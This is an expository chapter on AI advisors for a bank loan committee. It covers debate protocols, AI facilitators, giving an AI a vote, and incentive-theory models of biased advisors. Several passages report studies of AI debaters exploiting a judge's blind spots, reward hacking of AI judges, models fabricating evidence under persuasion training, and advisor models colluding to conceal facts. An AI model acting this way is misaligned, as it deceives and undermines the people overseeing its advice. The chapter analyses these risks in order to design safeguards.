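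In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that debaters in general can steer towards a judge's blind spots. This is a serious objection to the premise that lies are hard to defend, because some lies are easy to defend in front of a particular judge. There is some evidence that debaters learn to do this. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

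Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. Like any panel, a jury works only if its members have different weaknesses. If three jurors share a weakness that makes each of them wrong on 70% of cases involving seasonal businesses, and they otherwise err independently, the majority is wrong on 78.4% of those cases, which is more often than a single juror. Three loan officers who trained in the same office may well share such a weakness.

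*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) accepts that systematic error is a weak point and looks for protocols that give the right result even when human judgements are wrong on a small share of questions. Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how to decide what share to assume. The share is hard to estimate because people don't know their own blind spots, and a debater that finds one can make errors much more frequent than they were in testing.

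The other reply is that an opponent is still better than none, because a single persuasive advisor can exploit the same blind spot with no one to point it out. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* supports this with its finding that adding an opponent during training reduced how often a model won undeserved approval from an AI judge. The evidence from people is encouraging but limited. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the experiment measured how judges do on average, not against a debater free to pick the claim most likely to fool them.

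A bank that uses ordinary AI models faces less risk, because nobody has trained them to beat its committee. It can still search old cases for types of application on which debates misled members, and stop using debate for those types.

### When to hold a debate

A second opinion shows whether another advisor agrees, but a debate can't, because the two advisors argue opposite sides whatever is in the file. The committee should therefore ask two advisors for separate opinions first and hold a debate only if those opinions differ.

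This order also removes much of the objection to giving both sides equal time. When two equally accurate advisors disagree about a yes-or-no question, each is right half the time, so the group has no reason to favor either one at the start. Each advisor can argue for the answer it actually gave, which avoids the weakness of role-played dissent.

Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time and err independently. They agree on 62.5 of every 100 applications, and are right on 90% of those. A committee that follows the models when they agree and tosses a coin when they don't makes 75 correct decisions. If it settles 70% of the disagreements correctly after a debate, as Rahman's judges did, it makes 82.5. If it settles 59% correctly, roughly the final accuracy of Carro's debate judges, it makes about 78. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, they disagree on only 15 applications,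 and the committee makes about 78 correct decisions at the 70% rate and 76 at the 59% rate. The cases on which models disagree are probably harder than average, so the lower rate is the safer assumption.

Debating only the disputed cases also saves time. Each task in Rahman's experiment took about 11 minutes. At that pace, each committee member would spend more than 18 hours on debates if they covered all 100 applications, but less than three hours if they covered only the 15 disputed ones.

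A debate is less useful when one advisor is clearly more accurate. A 95% accurate model is usually right when a 75% accurate colleague disagrees with it, and giving them equal time would make the colleague's case look stronger than it is. The committee should keep the model's answer unless the colleague can point to a specific fact the model missed.

Debate is most promising when the dispute depends on something the committee can check. It suits long files, because the debaters can find the relevant pages and the members can read them. In the detective experiment, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This doesn't prove that looking for such evidence made them more accurate, but it is a good reason to make each debater quote the file and to have someone check the quotations. If the dispute is about whether a new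 restaurant will become fashionable, neither side has much to quote, and the committee may reward the better writer. A third independent opinion would be more useful than a debate in that case.

After the debate, each member should write down a verdict before anyone speaks. Some judges in Carro and colleagues' study then discussed the case with each other for up to ten minutes. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71, but their accuracy stayed at about 62 or 63%.

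## Using AI to run a group discussion

The judges who discussed a case after a debate had all read the same arguments, so they had little to tell each other. Discussion is more useful when members know different things and share them. An AI facilitator can prompt members to share what they know, even if it has no information about the decision itself.

### A hidden profile

Psychologists study this problem with the *hidden profile*, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone. Suppose the bank has money for one more loan this month, and the committee must choose between a garage and a bakery. Seven facts are relevant, each an equally important strength of one applicant.

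| | Garage | Bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows | Steady profits, owns its building, ten years in business | No missed payments |
| Only Ana knows | | Has signed a supermarket contract |
| Only Ben knows | | Has a fixed rent for five years |
| Only Carla knows | | Owner has savings for a bad year |
| **All facts** | **3 strengths** | **4 strengths** |

Each member sees three strengths for the garage and two for the bakery, so in an immediate vote all three would choose the garage, although the bakery is better. An AI advisor given only the common file would make the same mistake.

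Sharing some of the private facts may not be enough. If Ana and Ben mention theirs but Carla keeps quiet, Ana and Ben each count three strengths on both sides. Only Carla, who counts four for the bakery, can see the right answer.

Common facts also come up more often because more people can mention them. If each of three members mentions each fact she knows with a probability of 50%, a common fact comes up 87.5% of the time ($1 - 0.5^3$) and a private one 50% of the time. All three private facts come up in only one meeting out of eight. If a facilitator could raise the 50% to 70%, all three would come up in about one meeting out of three.

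*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people in real groups also tend to share facts that support the option they already like. Some contribute little because they expect others to do the work, and some hesitate to bring up information that contradicts the group.

### More facts but no better choices

Alsobay and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether a facilitator helps. They put 1,475 people into 281 groups, each with five decision-makers. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for an international sporting event.

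There were ten facts about each city. With each advantage counted as +1 and each drawback as −1, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on the facts each member had, Myloria scored 3 and neither of the other cities scored more than 2, so all five members had reason to start out wrongly preferring Myloria.

The researchers randomly assigned the groups to four conditions:

- 70 groups had no help.
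- 71 groups saw one message at the start, which told them that people might have different information and should encourage each other to share it.
- 70 groups had a sixth participant as a facilitator.
- 70 groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator. It posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

The core instructions for both the human and AI facilitators were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither knew anything about the cities. Alsobay and colleagues call this a *process* role, as opposed to a *content* role, in which the facilitator contributes information or recommends an option.

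| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | | +1.3 | +0.4 | +2.9 |
| Groups where every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups whose facts put Eldoron ahead | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Only the AI facilitator significantly increased the number of facts mentioned. This may be because it called on people directly more often, in 68% of its messages compared with 25% for the human facilitators. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so a professional might have done better.

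The extra facts did not lead to better choices. None of the differences in the bottom row is statistically significant. A rough 95% interval for the AI's effect runs from 23 percentage points worse than no help to 6 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely in this task.

The last two rows suggest why. Without help, 60% of groups mentioned facts that together favoured Eldoron, but only 31% chose it. The gap was wider with the AI facilitator. Many groups chose another city despite having the evidence in their chat, so lack of information was only part of the problem.

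Groups seem to have paid most attention to the city they had started with. A one-point change in Myloria's score had an 86% stronger association with the choice between Myloria and Eldoron than a one-point change in Eldoron's score. This correlation doesn't show how the members weighed the facts, but it fits the title of Alan Dennis's 1996 paper, "You can lead a group to information, but you can't make it think," which Alsobay and colleagues cite.

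Alsobay and colleagues also cite a review showing that groups choose the right option much more often when every member has all the facts from the start. So the loan committee could collect everyone's notes before the meeting and circulate one merged list. This goes against the advice to record separate judgements first. Separate judgements are valuable when everyone has read the same file, but they can commit the whole committee to a mistake when each member has seen a different part of it. The committee should therefore pool its facts before recording judgements.

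Participants rated the AI better than the human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators. Some people liked its reminders to contribute, while others felt singled out.

### Intervening only when it might help

A facilitator that speaks every 90 seconds will sometimes interrupt a useful exchange. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested one that adapts to the conversation. In a hidden-profile task, 138 groups of three people had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw six ratings per candidate, four of which were shared with the whole group and two of which only that member saw.

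The facilitator, which ran on GPT-5, didn't know the ratings. It worked as follows:

1. After each new message, it scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help. It could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member, or act as a devil's advocate by presenting an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast.
2. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote that message. Otherwise it stayed silent.
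3. If someone had posted in the meantime, the system dropped the message and started again.

In 46 groups, everyone saw the facilitator's messages. In another 46, each member had a private facilitator, and the last 46 groups had none. Without a facilitator, 15 groups (32.6%) unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 26 groups (56.5%) for each kind of facilitator. Both improvements were significant (p = 0.022 for each).

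However, this measure counts a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so it mixes accuracy with agreement. Córdova and colleagues also report how much facilitation raised the odds of a unanimous vote. Working backwards from those odds ratios gives the following numbers of groups:

| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
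| Unanimous for a worse candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Not unanimous | 23 | 9 | 8 |

Unanimous groups were right 65% of the time without a facilitator and about 70% of the time with one. Facilitation therefore mainly increased the number of unanimous votes, with little improvement in their accuracy. Consistent with this, facilitated groups posted almost 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate.

That still helps a group that must agree, such as a jury. The loan committee decides by majority, so it would also need to know how many of the divided groups had a majority for the best candidate. If half did in every condition, majority decisions would have been right in about 58% of groups without a facilitator and 66% with one, an improvement of 8 percentage points instead of 24.

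As in the Microsoft experiment, sharing more facts was not consistently accompanied by better choices. Of six private facts about the best candidate, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 without a facilitator, 1.9 with private facilitators and 2.3 with a shared one. Only the increase with a shared facilitator was significant, but the same number of groups chose correctly with each kind of facilitator.

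Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator did better than the Microsoft one because it targeted known problems and intervened only when that seemed useful. The task may also explain the difference. Their participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so one member had reason to favour the right candidate from the start. In the earlier hidden-profile experiment by Schulz-Hardt's team, groups that started out divided also did better than groups that shared a wrong preference.

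The experiment can't show which intervention worked, because every facilitator could use all three. Nearly all participants with a facilitator received a summary and most saw a devil's advocate message, while nudges were less common. A version with only summaries would show whether the devil's advocate adds anything. The analysis also left out 48 groups, mostly because someone didn't cast a final vote. Leaving them out could bias the results if the facilitator affected who stayed until the end.

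Participants preferred the shared facilitator and rated it significantly higher on seven of eight questions. Some participants with private facilitators disliked that members received different messages. Both versions produced the same number of correct decisions, so the loan committee should probably choose the shared one, whose messages everyone can check.

### Dividing money among charities

The hidden-profile experiments used problems with a correct answer, so the researchers could tell whether a facilitator had led a group towards a worse one. But many committees have to divide a budget between good causes, and no answer is plainly right. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of decision with real money.

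The Google DeepMind researchers asked 879 participants, in groups of three, to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, a group considered three of the charities. Each member proposed a split, the group discussed the proposals by text for five minutes, and each member then gave a final split. Groups that ended closer to agreement had more influence over the real donations.

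The first study, with 68 groups, compared three AI models that had a short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 225 groups, compared two strategies with having no facilitator, and every group tried all three in random order:

- The *summariser* restated members' views and pointed out agreements and tensions. Its instructions told it not to suggest figures or introduce ideas.
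- The *principles* facilitator spoke only when it identified one of six problems, such as a quiet member, agreement without reasons, or people talking past each other. It, too, had instructions not to introduce ideas.

Neither strategy raised agreement significantly more than having no facilitator. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the principles facilitator. The facilitators had little room to improve on this, because at least half of the discussions without one ended in complete agreement.

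Participation, measured by how many messages each member sent, didn't become more equal either. Yet when participants later explained why they preferred an AI facilitator, many said that it had made sure everyone was heard. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". It appears mainly in those explanations, since in ratings given just after each discussion, people felt about as heard without a facilitator (4.5 out of 5) as with one (4.4).

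Some of the facilitators wrote a lot. In the first study, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words per five-minute discussion, while the three members together wrote 116. GPT-5 mini wrote even more. Participants still preferred these two to Claude 4.5 Haiku, which averaged 226 words.

The facilitators also seem to have changed where the money went. In the second study, participants gave the Global Fund for Women an average share that was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles facilitator than without one, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser (p < 0.001). An average charity received a third of the budget in its round, so the larger drop is about a sixth of a typical share. Nobody had told the facilitators to favour or oppose any charity.

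Parisi and colleagues' explanation, based on the transcripts, is that facilitators repeated members' proposed splits, which made unusual proposals more prominent and perhaps more respectable. In one published example from the first study, Gemini combined the members' preferences into a 50/50/0 split, leaving one charity with nothing.

I find the shift plausible but the explanation incomplete. A facilitator that repeated any unusual proposal should raise a charity's share about as often as it lowered it, unless most of the unusual proposals for the Global Fund for Women were low. The analysis was also exploratory. With nine charities and two strategies, there were 18 possible shifts to find, although a p-value below 0.001 remains significant after correcting for that many. I am more concerned that the test assumes independent observations, because three people who have just agreed on a split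 don't give independent answers. If the researchers counted each person separately, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

### Drafting a statement for the group

An AI system can also write the proposal that the group votes on. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the *Habermas Machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The process resembles peer review among AI advisors, except that people write the opinions and criticisms, and the AI drafts and revises the proposal.

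Groups of about five people considered questions of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had five steps:

1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model wrote many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. Members ranked the best statements themselves, then privately criticised the winner.
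4. The system wrote revised statements using the criticisms, and members ranked those.
5. Members chose between the winning first statement and the winning revision.

The election rule has to work even when several drafts are nearly identical. Suppose three of five members want a cautious statement and two want a bold one, but the model has written three almost identical cautious drafts. If the three cautious members each pick a different draft, the bold statement wins with two votes, even though each cautious draft would beat it three to two in a head-to-head comparison. The Habermas Machine uses full rankings and a rule that prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote.

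To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. Mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the AI's. Members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

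This is a modest advantage over people who weren't professional mediators. The human mediators also had no round of criticism, so the comparison covers only first drafts.

The criticisms improved the statements. Across three sets of groups, members preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. They might have liked it simply because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the AI saw only some of them. Groups ranked statements higher when the AI had seen the criticisms.

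Members' positions also moved closer together after AI mediation, which didn't happen when people only exchanged opinions. The same team replicated its main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of British residents.

None of this shows that the groups reached better decisions, because the questions had no right answers. In the hidden-profile example, Ana, Ben and Carla would all write that they preferred the garage, and a faithful drafter would produce a clear statement favouring it, which everyone would endorse. The bank could reduce this risk by asking members to list every fact they know instead of only giving an opinion.

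The statement may also give some members' views more weight than others. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, but the revised ones gave minority views extra weight. That may be a good way to protect dissenters, but it could also encourage members to criticise a statement they mostly accept in order to pull it closer to their own view.

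According to the essay, a second problem is that the model may predict preferences less accurately for some people, such as those who don't write in standard English. Members can partly correct this when they rank the drafts themselves, but they can't choose a draft the system never showed them.

The CACM blog post *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. In the experiments, members wrote privately to a system instead of talking to each other. That may suit people who would otherwise argue, but members of a loan committee who work together every week also need to understand how the others think.

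### Giving the AI a vote

None of these four research teams gave the AI a vote. Córdova and colleagues cite the closest evidence, a field experiment on product ideas at a company. An "AI teammate" raised individuals' performance to about the level of a team, but it did not significantly improve the performance of teams. This doesn't settle whether an AI should vote, but some of the consequences of giving it a vote can be worked out with arithmetic.

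Suppose the three committee members are each right 70% of the time, the AI model is right 75% of the time, and all four err independently. A majority vote of the members is right on 78.4% of applications. If the AI casts a fourth vote and breaks ties, accuracy rises to 81.6%.

But the AI then has far more power than each member, although each also has one vote. When the members split 2–1, the AI can side with the majority and win, or side with the minority and break the resulting 2–2 tie. It therefore decides the 63% of applications on which the members disagree, and loses only when all three oppose it. The final decision matches the AI's vote 89% of the time and any one member's vote 71% of the time.

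If an AI replaced one of the three members, it would have one vote, and the committee would be right 80.5% of the time. That is nearly as accurate, but the bank would lose a person who may know something that isn't in the file.

These figures assume that members vote before they see the AI's vote. If Ben always copies it, the AI effectively has two votes.

A vote is also a poor way to share information. Suppose an AI has read everyone's notes and listed the bakery's four strengths. If it voted for the bakery, it would still be outvoted three to one. Showing the committee the list would do more good. The bank would also have to decide who answers for a bad loan approved because of the AI's vote, since it can't hold the AI responsible.

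### Choosing a role for the AI

The AI's role determines what it can get wrong and how easily members can notice.

| Role | What the AI does | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompter | Asks people to share facts or reasons | Interrupts, puts people on the spot, or draws out facts that nobody uses |
| Summariser | Restates what members have said | Omits a fact or makes an unusual proposal too prominent |
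| Drafter | Writes the proposal that members vote on | Limits the options, or finds wording that everyone accepts for a bad choice |
| Voting member | Counts towards the decision | Settles close cases and may count twice if members copy it |

Members can see when an AI's vote changed the result, but its influence through a summary is harder to notice. If an AI summarises the discussion of the two loans and leaves out the bakery's supermarket contract, a 4–3 lead becomes a 3–3 tie, even though everything in the summary is true. Telling the AI to stay neutral doesn't prevent this, because any summary has to leave something out.

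The bank would also struggle to detect such influence in its records. Suppose the committee normally approves half of all applications, and a facilitator changes that rate by 5.5 percentage points, the largest shift in the charity study. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the bank would need to compare about 1,300 decisions made with the facilitator and 1,300 made without it. A committee that handles a few hundred applications a year would take years to make that many decisions.

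Before the committee votes, the chair should ask all members to confirm that the AI facilitator's summary includes the facts they contributed. If only one member knew a fact, that member may be the only person who would notice that it was missing. For proposals about money, the summary should list every member's figures in a fixed order, so that the facilitator cannot choose which ones to repeat.

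For most loan decisions, I would start with an AI that merges members' notes into one list before the meeting and prompts quiet members during it. The committee can then compare the list with its preferred choice, and members can vote separately.

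## Guarding against advisors with aims of their own

The bank's advisors have so far made mistakes without favouring either answer. But a loan broker that earns a commission on every approval could supply the bank with an AI model that recommends approval too often. Faulty training can also give a model a slant that nobody intended. Saying that either model "wants" approval means only that its advice is systematically biased towards approval.

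An advisor with a stake in the decision chooses what to say and what to leave out, and that choice may depend on who else is advising. Economists have worked out when a second such advisor helps.

### Facts the committee can check

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can conceal facts but can't falsify them.

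Under those rules, a single biased advisor may be enough. Suppose the broker's model can see how many payments an applicant has missed. It reports a clean record because that helps the loan go through, so if it stays silent, the committee can infer that the applicant has missed at least one payment. An applicant who has missed exactly one then looks better if the model reports it, so silence implies two or more. The same reasoning repeats until silence implies the worst possible record.

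This works only if the committee knows which facts the model has and what the broker wants, and assumes the worst about anything the model doesn't report. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among advisors doesn't generally protect a less sophisticated committee, but it can if the advisors' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, an insurer that covers the bank's losses would have good reason to supply a model that reports what the broker's model leaves out.

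Silence is harder to interpret when an advisor may not know the answer, a problem that *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants have missed payments, and the broker's model has records for 40 of them and for 40 of the other 50. It reports only the 40 clean records. Of the remaining 60 applicants, 50 have missed payments and 10 haven't, but the group can't tell whose records were withheld and whose were missing. With the same records, the insurer's model would reveal 40 of the 50 applicants who missed payments.

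The rule against lying matters even more. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on two opposed, well-informed advisors when misreporting is too difficult or risky to be worthwhile. A language model can invent a fact without effort or risk. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that models fabricated evidence more than four times as often after researchers rewarded them solely for changing a listener's beliefs. Milgrom and Roberts' argument therefore applies to AI advisors only where someone checks the advisors' claims against documents.

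### Opinions nobody can check

Some advice comes with no document to support it. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who consults two informed but biased experts one after the other.

Suppose the bank could safely lend a business $100,000, and both experts know this but can't prove it. The first wants the loan to be $20,000 larger than is safe, and the second wants it to be $30,000 larger. If the first recommends $120,000, the second has no reason to correct it. Krishna and Morgan found that when both experts lean the same way, consulting both is never better than consulting one.

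If the second expert prefers loans that are too small, it has a reason to object, and consulting both experts always helps. The committee still won't learn everything, because an expert who wants small loans might also object to an honest recommendation of $100,000. Krishna and Morgan show that the experts may reveal the full truth if the procedure allows rebuttals.

### Paying advocates to search

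In those models, the advisors already have the information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked in *Advocates* how to get people to look for it. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the argument in a simple form in *Sequential Advocacy*.

The bank reviews a customer's credit limit and can raise it, cut it or leave it alone. There may be good reasons to raise it and good reasons to cut it. Looking for either kind costs an analyst $300 worth of effort and succeeds half the time. If both searches succeed, the reasons cancel and the limit stays where it is. The bank can't prove how hard anyone searched or what they found, so it can only base pay on the decision.

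A single analyst who gets a bonus for any change will search only one side, because a second search costs $300 and doesn't make a change more likely. The chance of a change is one half whether the analyst searches one side or both, since two successes cancel out. A bonus for leaving the limit alone wouldn't help, because the analyst could collect it by doing no work.

The bank can instead hire two analysts and pay each only if it decides in her favor. Each wins when she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which happens 25% of the time, so a $1,200 bonus pays her $300 on average, enough to cover the cost of her effort.

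Beniers and colleagues point out that once one advocate has found evidence, her opponent can at best force a draw, and will stop looking unless the bank pays for draws too. They suggest having the advocates search in turn, so that the bank can set the second one's bonus after seeing what the first has found. This costs the bank less, but it either takes longer or leaves less time for each search.

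An AI model can search a file for evidence on both sides very cheaply, so this argument is weaker for AI than for human analysts. It would matter again if a vendor decided how much computing to spend on each case and earned more from one answer than from another.

### When the advisors' aims balance

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, asked how well a person can do with several AI advisors when none of them shares her aims. In their motivating example, a doctor consults several models, each of which prefers good treatment, all else being equal, but also favours its own company's drugs. If every relevant drug company has a model, these biases cancel out, and the average of the models' preferences matches the doctor's.

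The general condition is as follows. Let $u(a,y)$ be the value to the user of decision $a$ when the facts are $y$, and let $U_i(a,y)$ be its value to advisor $i$, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights $w_i$, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant $c$ such that

$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every decision and every state of the facts. In words, some weighted mixture of the advisors' interests must come within $\varepsilon$ of the user's. Nobody needs to know the weights.

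Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and the same payoffs apply to the bank. Two thirds of applicants would repay. The table shows what each party gains from each outcome.

| | Approve, would repay | Approve, would default | Refuse, would repay | Refuse, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Broker's model | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
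| Insurer's model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The committee's payoff is the sum of the other two, so the condition holds exactly except for scale. Without advice, the committee would approve everyone and average $\frac{2}{3} \times 2 + \frac{1}{3} \times 1 = \frac{5}{3}$, compared with 2 if it had perfect information.

First suppose each advisor behaves as if it were the only one. The broker's model reveals nothing, since the committee will approve everyone anyway. The insurer's model warns about every applicant who would default and half of those who would repay. An applicant with a warning then has a 50% chance of defaulting, and if the committee breaks ties by refusing, it refuses all of them. The committee averages $\frac{5}{3}$ again, so the two advisors have added nothing, even though their interests are perfectly balanced.

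The result changes when the advisors take each other into account. The insurer's warnings stop half of the good loans, so the broker averages only $\frac{2}{3}$. The broker would get $\frac{4}{3}$ if it used its model to reveal exactly who would repay, so it has reason to do that. The committee then makes every decision correctly and averages 2.

Collina and colleagues prove that this holds generally. In any *equilibrium*, meaning a set of advice policies from which no single advisor would gain by changing its own, the user does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with a perfectly aligned advisor. They argue that if the user were doing much worse than that, she would gain from an advisor switching to the aligned advisor's policy. Her interests are nearly a mixture of the advisors' interests, so at least one advisor would also gain by switching, which an equilibrium rules out.

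The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The advisors must fix their policies in advance, the user must know those policies and draw the right conclusions, and all the advisors must have the same information. If only the broker's model knew that an applicant was about to lose a contract, the insurer's model couldn't reveal this. The basic version also requires that a single aligned advisor could convey the best decision. Another version drops this requirement by having the user evaluate all the providers and then sign up with the one that serves her best.

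### Evidence for the balance condition

Collina and colleagues first tested whether mixtures of AI models come closer to a user's views than any single model does. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user and rated 1,000 moral scenarios. The advisors were the same model given 100 rewordings of the user's prompt. The best mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single advisor. In a second test, where the target was people's average film ratings, the reduction was up to 75%, but a plain average of the advisors did worse than the best single advisor. In a third test, mixtures of nine language models matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any one of the models.

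These results make the condition more plausible but don't establish it. Most of the advisors differed in the wording of their instructions, and none had a commercial stake in the answer. The tests also measured average error, while the condition limits the largest error across all decisions and facts. For example, a mixture could match the committee on nearly every loan and still favour one large borrower.

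The researchers also computed equilibria for small invented games and one based on film ratings, with up to six advisors. The user never did worse than the theorem predicted, and in most cases adding a second advisor significantly improved the user's outcome. These computations illustrate the mathematics but can't show how companies or real models behave. None of the tests had people make decisions using the advice.

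### Three advisors with the same bias

If two more brokers' models with the same payoffs as the first replace the insurer's model, the condition fails, because any mixture of three identical interests is that same interest. When all three models disclose nothing, the committee approves everyone and each broker averages $\frac{5}{3}$. Full disclosure would give each broker only $\frac{4}{3}$, so no broker has a reason to disclose. The committee also averages $\frac{5}{3}$, the same as with no advisors.

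Differences between the models don't help if the models still share a bias. In the next table, each model especially favours one type of business. Each number is how much more an approval is worth to the model than to the committee.

| | Builders | Farms | Shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +5 | +2 | +2 |
| Model B | +2 | +5 | +2 |
| Model C | +2 | +2 | +5 |
| *Average* | *+3* | *+3* | *+3* |

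Equal weights remove the favouritism between types of business but leave a bonus of 3 for every approval. The constant $c$ can't remove that bonus, because $c$ applies equally to approvals and refusals. If the first model's numbers had been +2, −1 and −1, and the others' had followed the same pattern, the average would have been zero.

Collina and colleagues show that a large enough set of imperfect models probably satisfies the condition if each model's interests equal the user's on average and the models' deviations are independent. By their formula, 254 models are enough to bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.1 with 95% probability for a yes-or-no decision with two possible outcomes. But adding models can't remove a slant that every developer shares, just as averaging honest estimates can't remove a shared error.

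Models from rival developers could well err in the same direction. They already share many honest mistakes, and similar training could give them similar aims too. If several vendors reward their models for winning customers over, all of those models may learn to exaggerate. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models for market success made them misaligned. Collina and colleagues found that competition helps when the user knows each advisor's policy and so isn't misled by it, but competition for users who can't spot false claims rewards those claims.

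Competing vendors also serve other customers. Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu (2025) modelled the firms that advise shareholders on how to vote. In their model, the firms tailor their advice to the average investor, which can skew the results of votes. A small bank that lends mainly to farmers might likewise get advice suited to big-city lenders. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), a follow-up to Collina's work, extends the guarantee to many different users, provided that each vendor can offer each user a personalised model. If each vendor must offer a single model to all users, the guarantee can fail.

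### Advisors that coordinate

Advisors can also defeat the guarantee by acting together. Suppose the panel has three brokers' models and the insurer's model. The condition holds because a mixture can ignore two of the brokers' models. But if all four models reveal nothing, each broker gains $\frac{1}{3}$ compared with full disclosure, or 1 in total, while the insurer loses $\frac{2}{3}$. The brokers could pay the insurer to keep its model silent and still gain. With only one broker, the deal would fail because the broker's gain of $\frac{1}{3}$ wouldn't cover the insurer's loss.

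Collina and colleagues' equilibrium covers only advisors that change their policies one at a time, so it doesn't rule out such deals. The companies might not need to negotiate. If one bought the others, it would have the same incentive to keep all the models quiet. Copies of one model might also make the same omissions without communicating, because they respond to the same file in the same way.

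### Advisors that persuade better than people

The committee may also fail to draw the right conclusions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how far AI models can move people's opinions. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or human persuader.

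The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the topics and could win up to £1,000. Coaching 43 of the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

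Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made between four and five. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, its claims fell to about 12 and it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up.

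Participants in these experiments answered opinion questions and heard one persuader at a time, so the results don't show how a committee would decide after hearing rival advisors. The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But this fading would do little to protect a bank that decides on a loan the same afternoon.

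The results suggest that opposed interests don't protect a committee well enough if one side can produce far more material. If one of 37 claims is false and the committee can check only five at random, it has a 14% chance of finding the false one. If each advisor may make only five claims, the committee can check them all.

### Safeguards for the loan committee

To limit and check advisors' claims, the committee should give every advisor the same short list of questions, covering for example missed payments, other debts and major customers, and require a page reference for each answer. A fixed list makes it obvious when an advisor leaves a question unanswered, which Milgrom and Roberts' argument depends on. When one advisor answers "not known", the committee can ask an advisor with the opposite interest. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that shorter, slower messages are less persuasive, but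 not that they improve decisions. The debate experiments with hidden texts offer some support for requiring page references.

The bank should choose advisors whose interests oppose one another. Using different developers is a start, but the bank should also ask how each vendor makes its money. It can test for a slant by submitting old applications twice, changing only a detail that should be irrelevant, such as whether the applicant would buy the vendor's insurance. If the change makes every model more favourable, the panel shares a bias. Collina and colleagues have tested mixtures of models' opinions, but not whether commercial advisors' interests offset one another.

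**The committee can question its advisors separately**, as the user does in Collina and colleagues' model. This prevents advisors from agreeing on a story during the case, but they can still arrive with the same one. The committee can then pass each advisor's claims to its rivals for rebuttal, and Krishna and Morgan found the largest benefit from rebuttal. Collina and colleagues assumed private questioning in their theory and didn't test it on advisors that were trying to collude.

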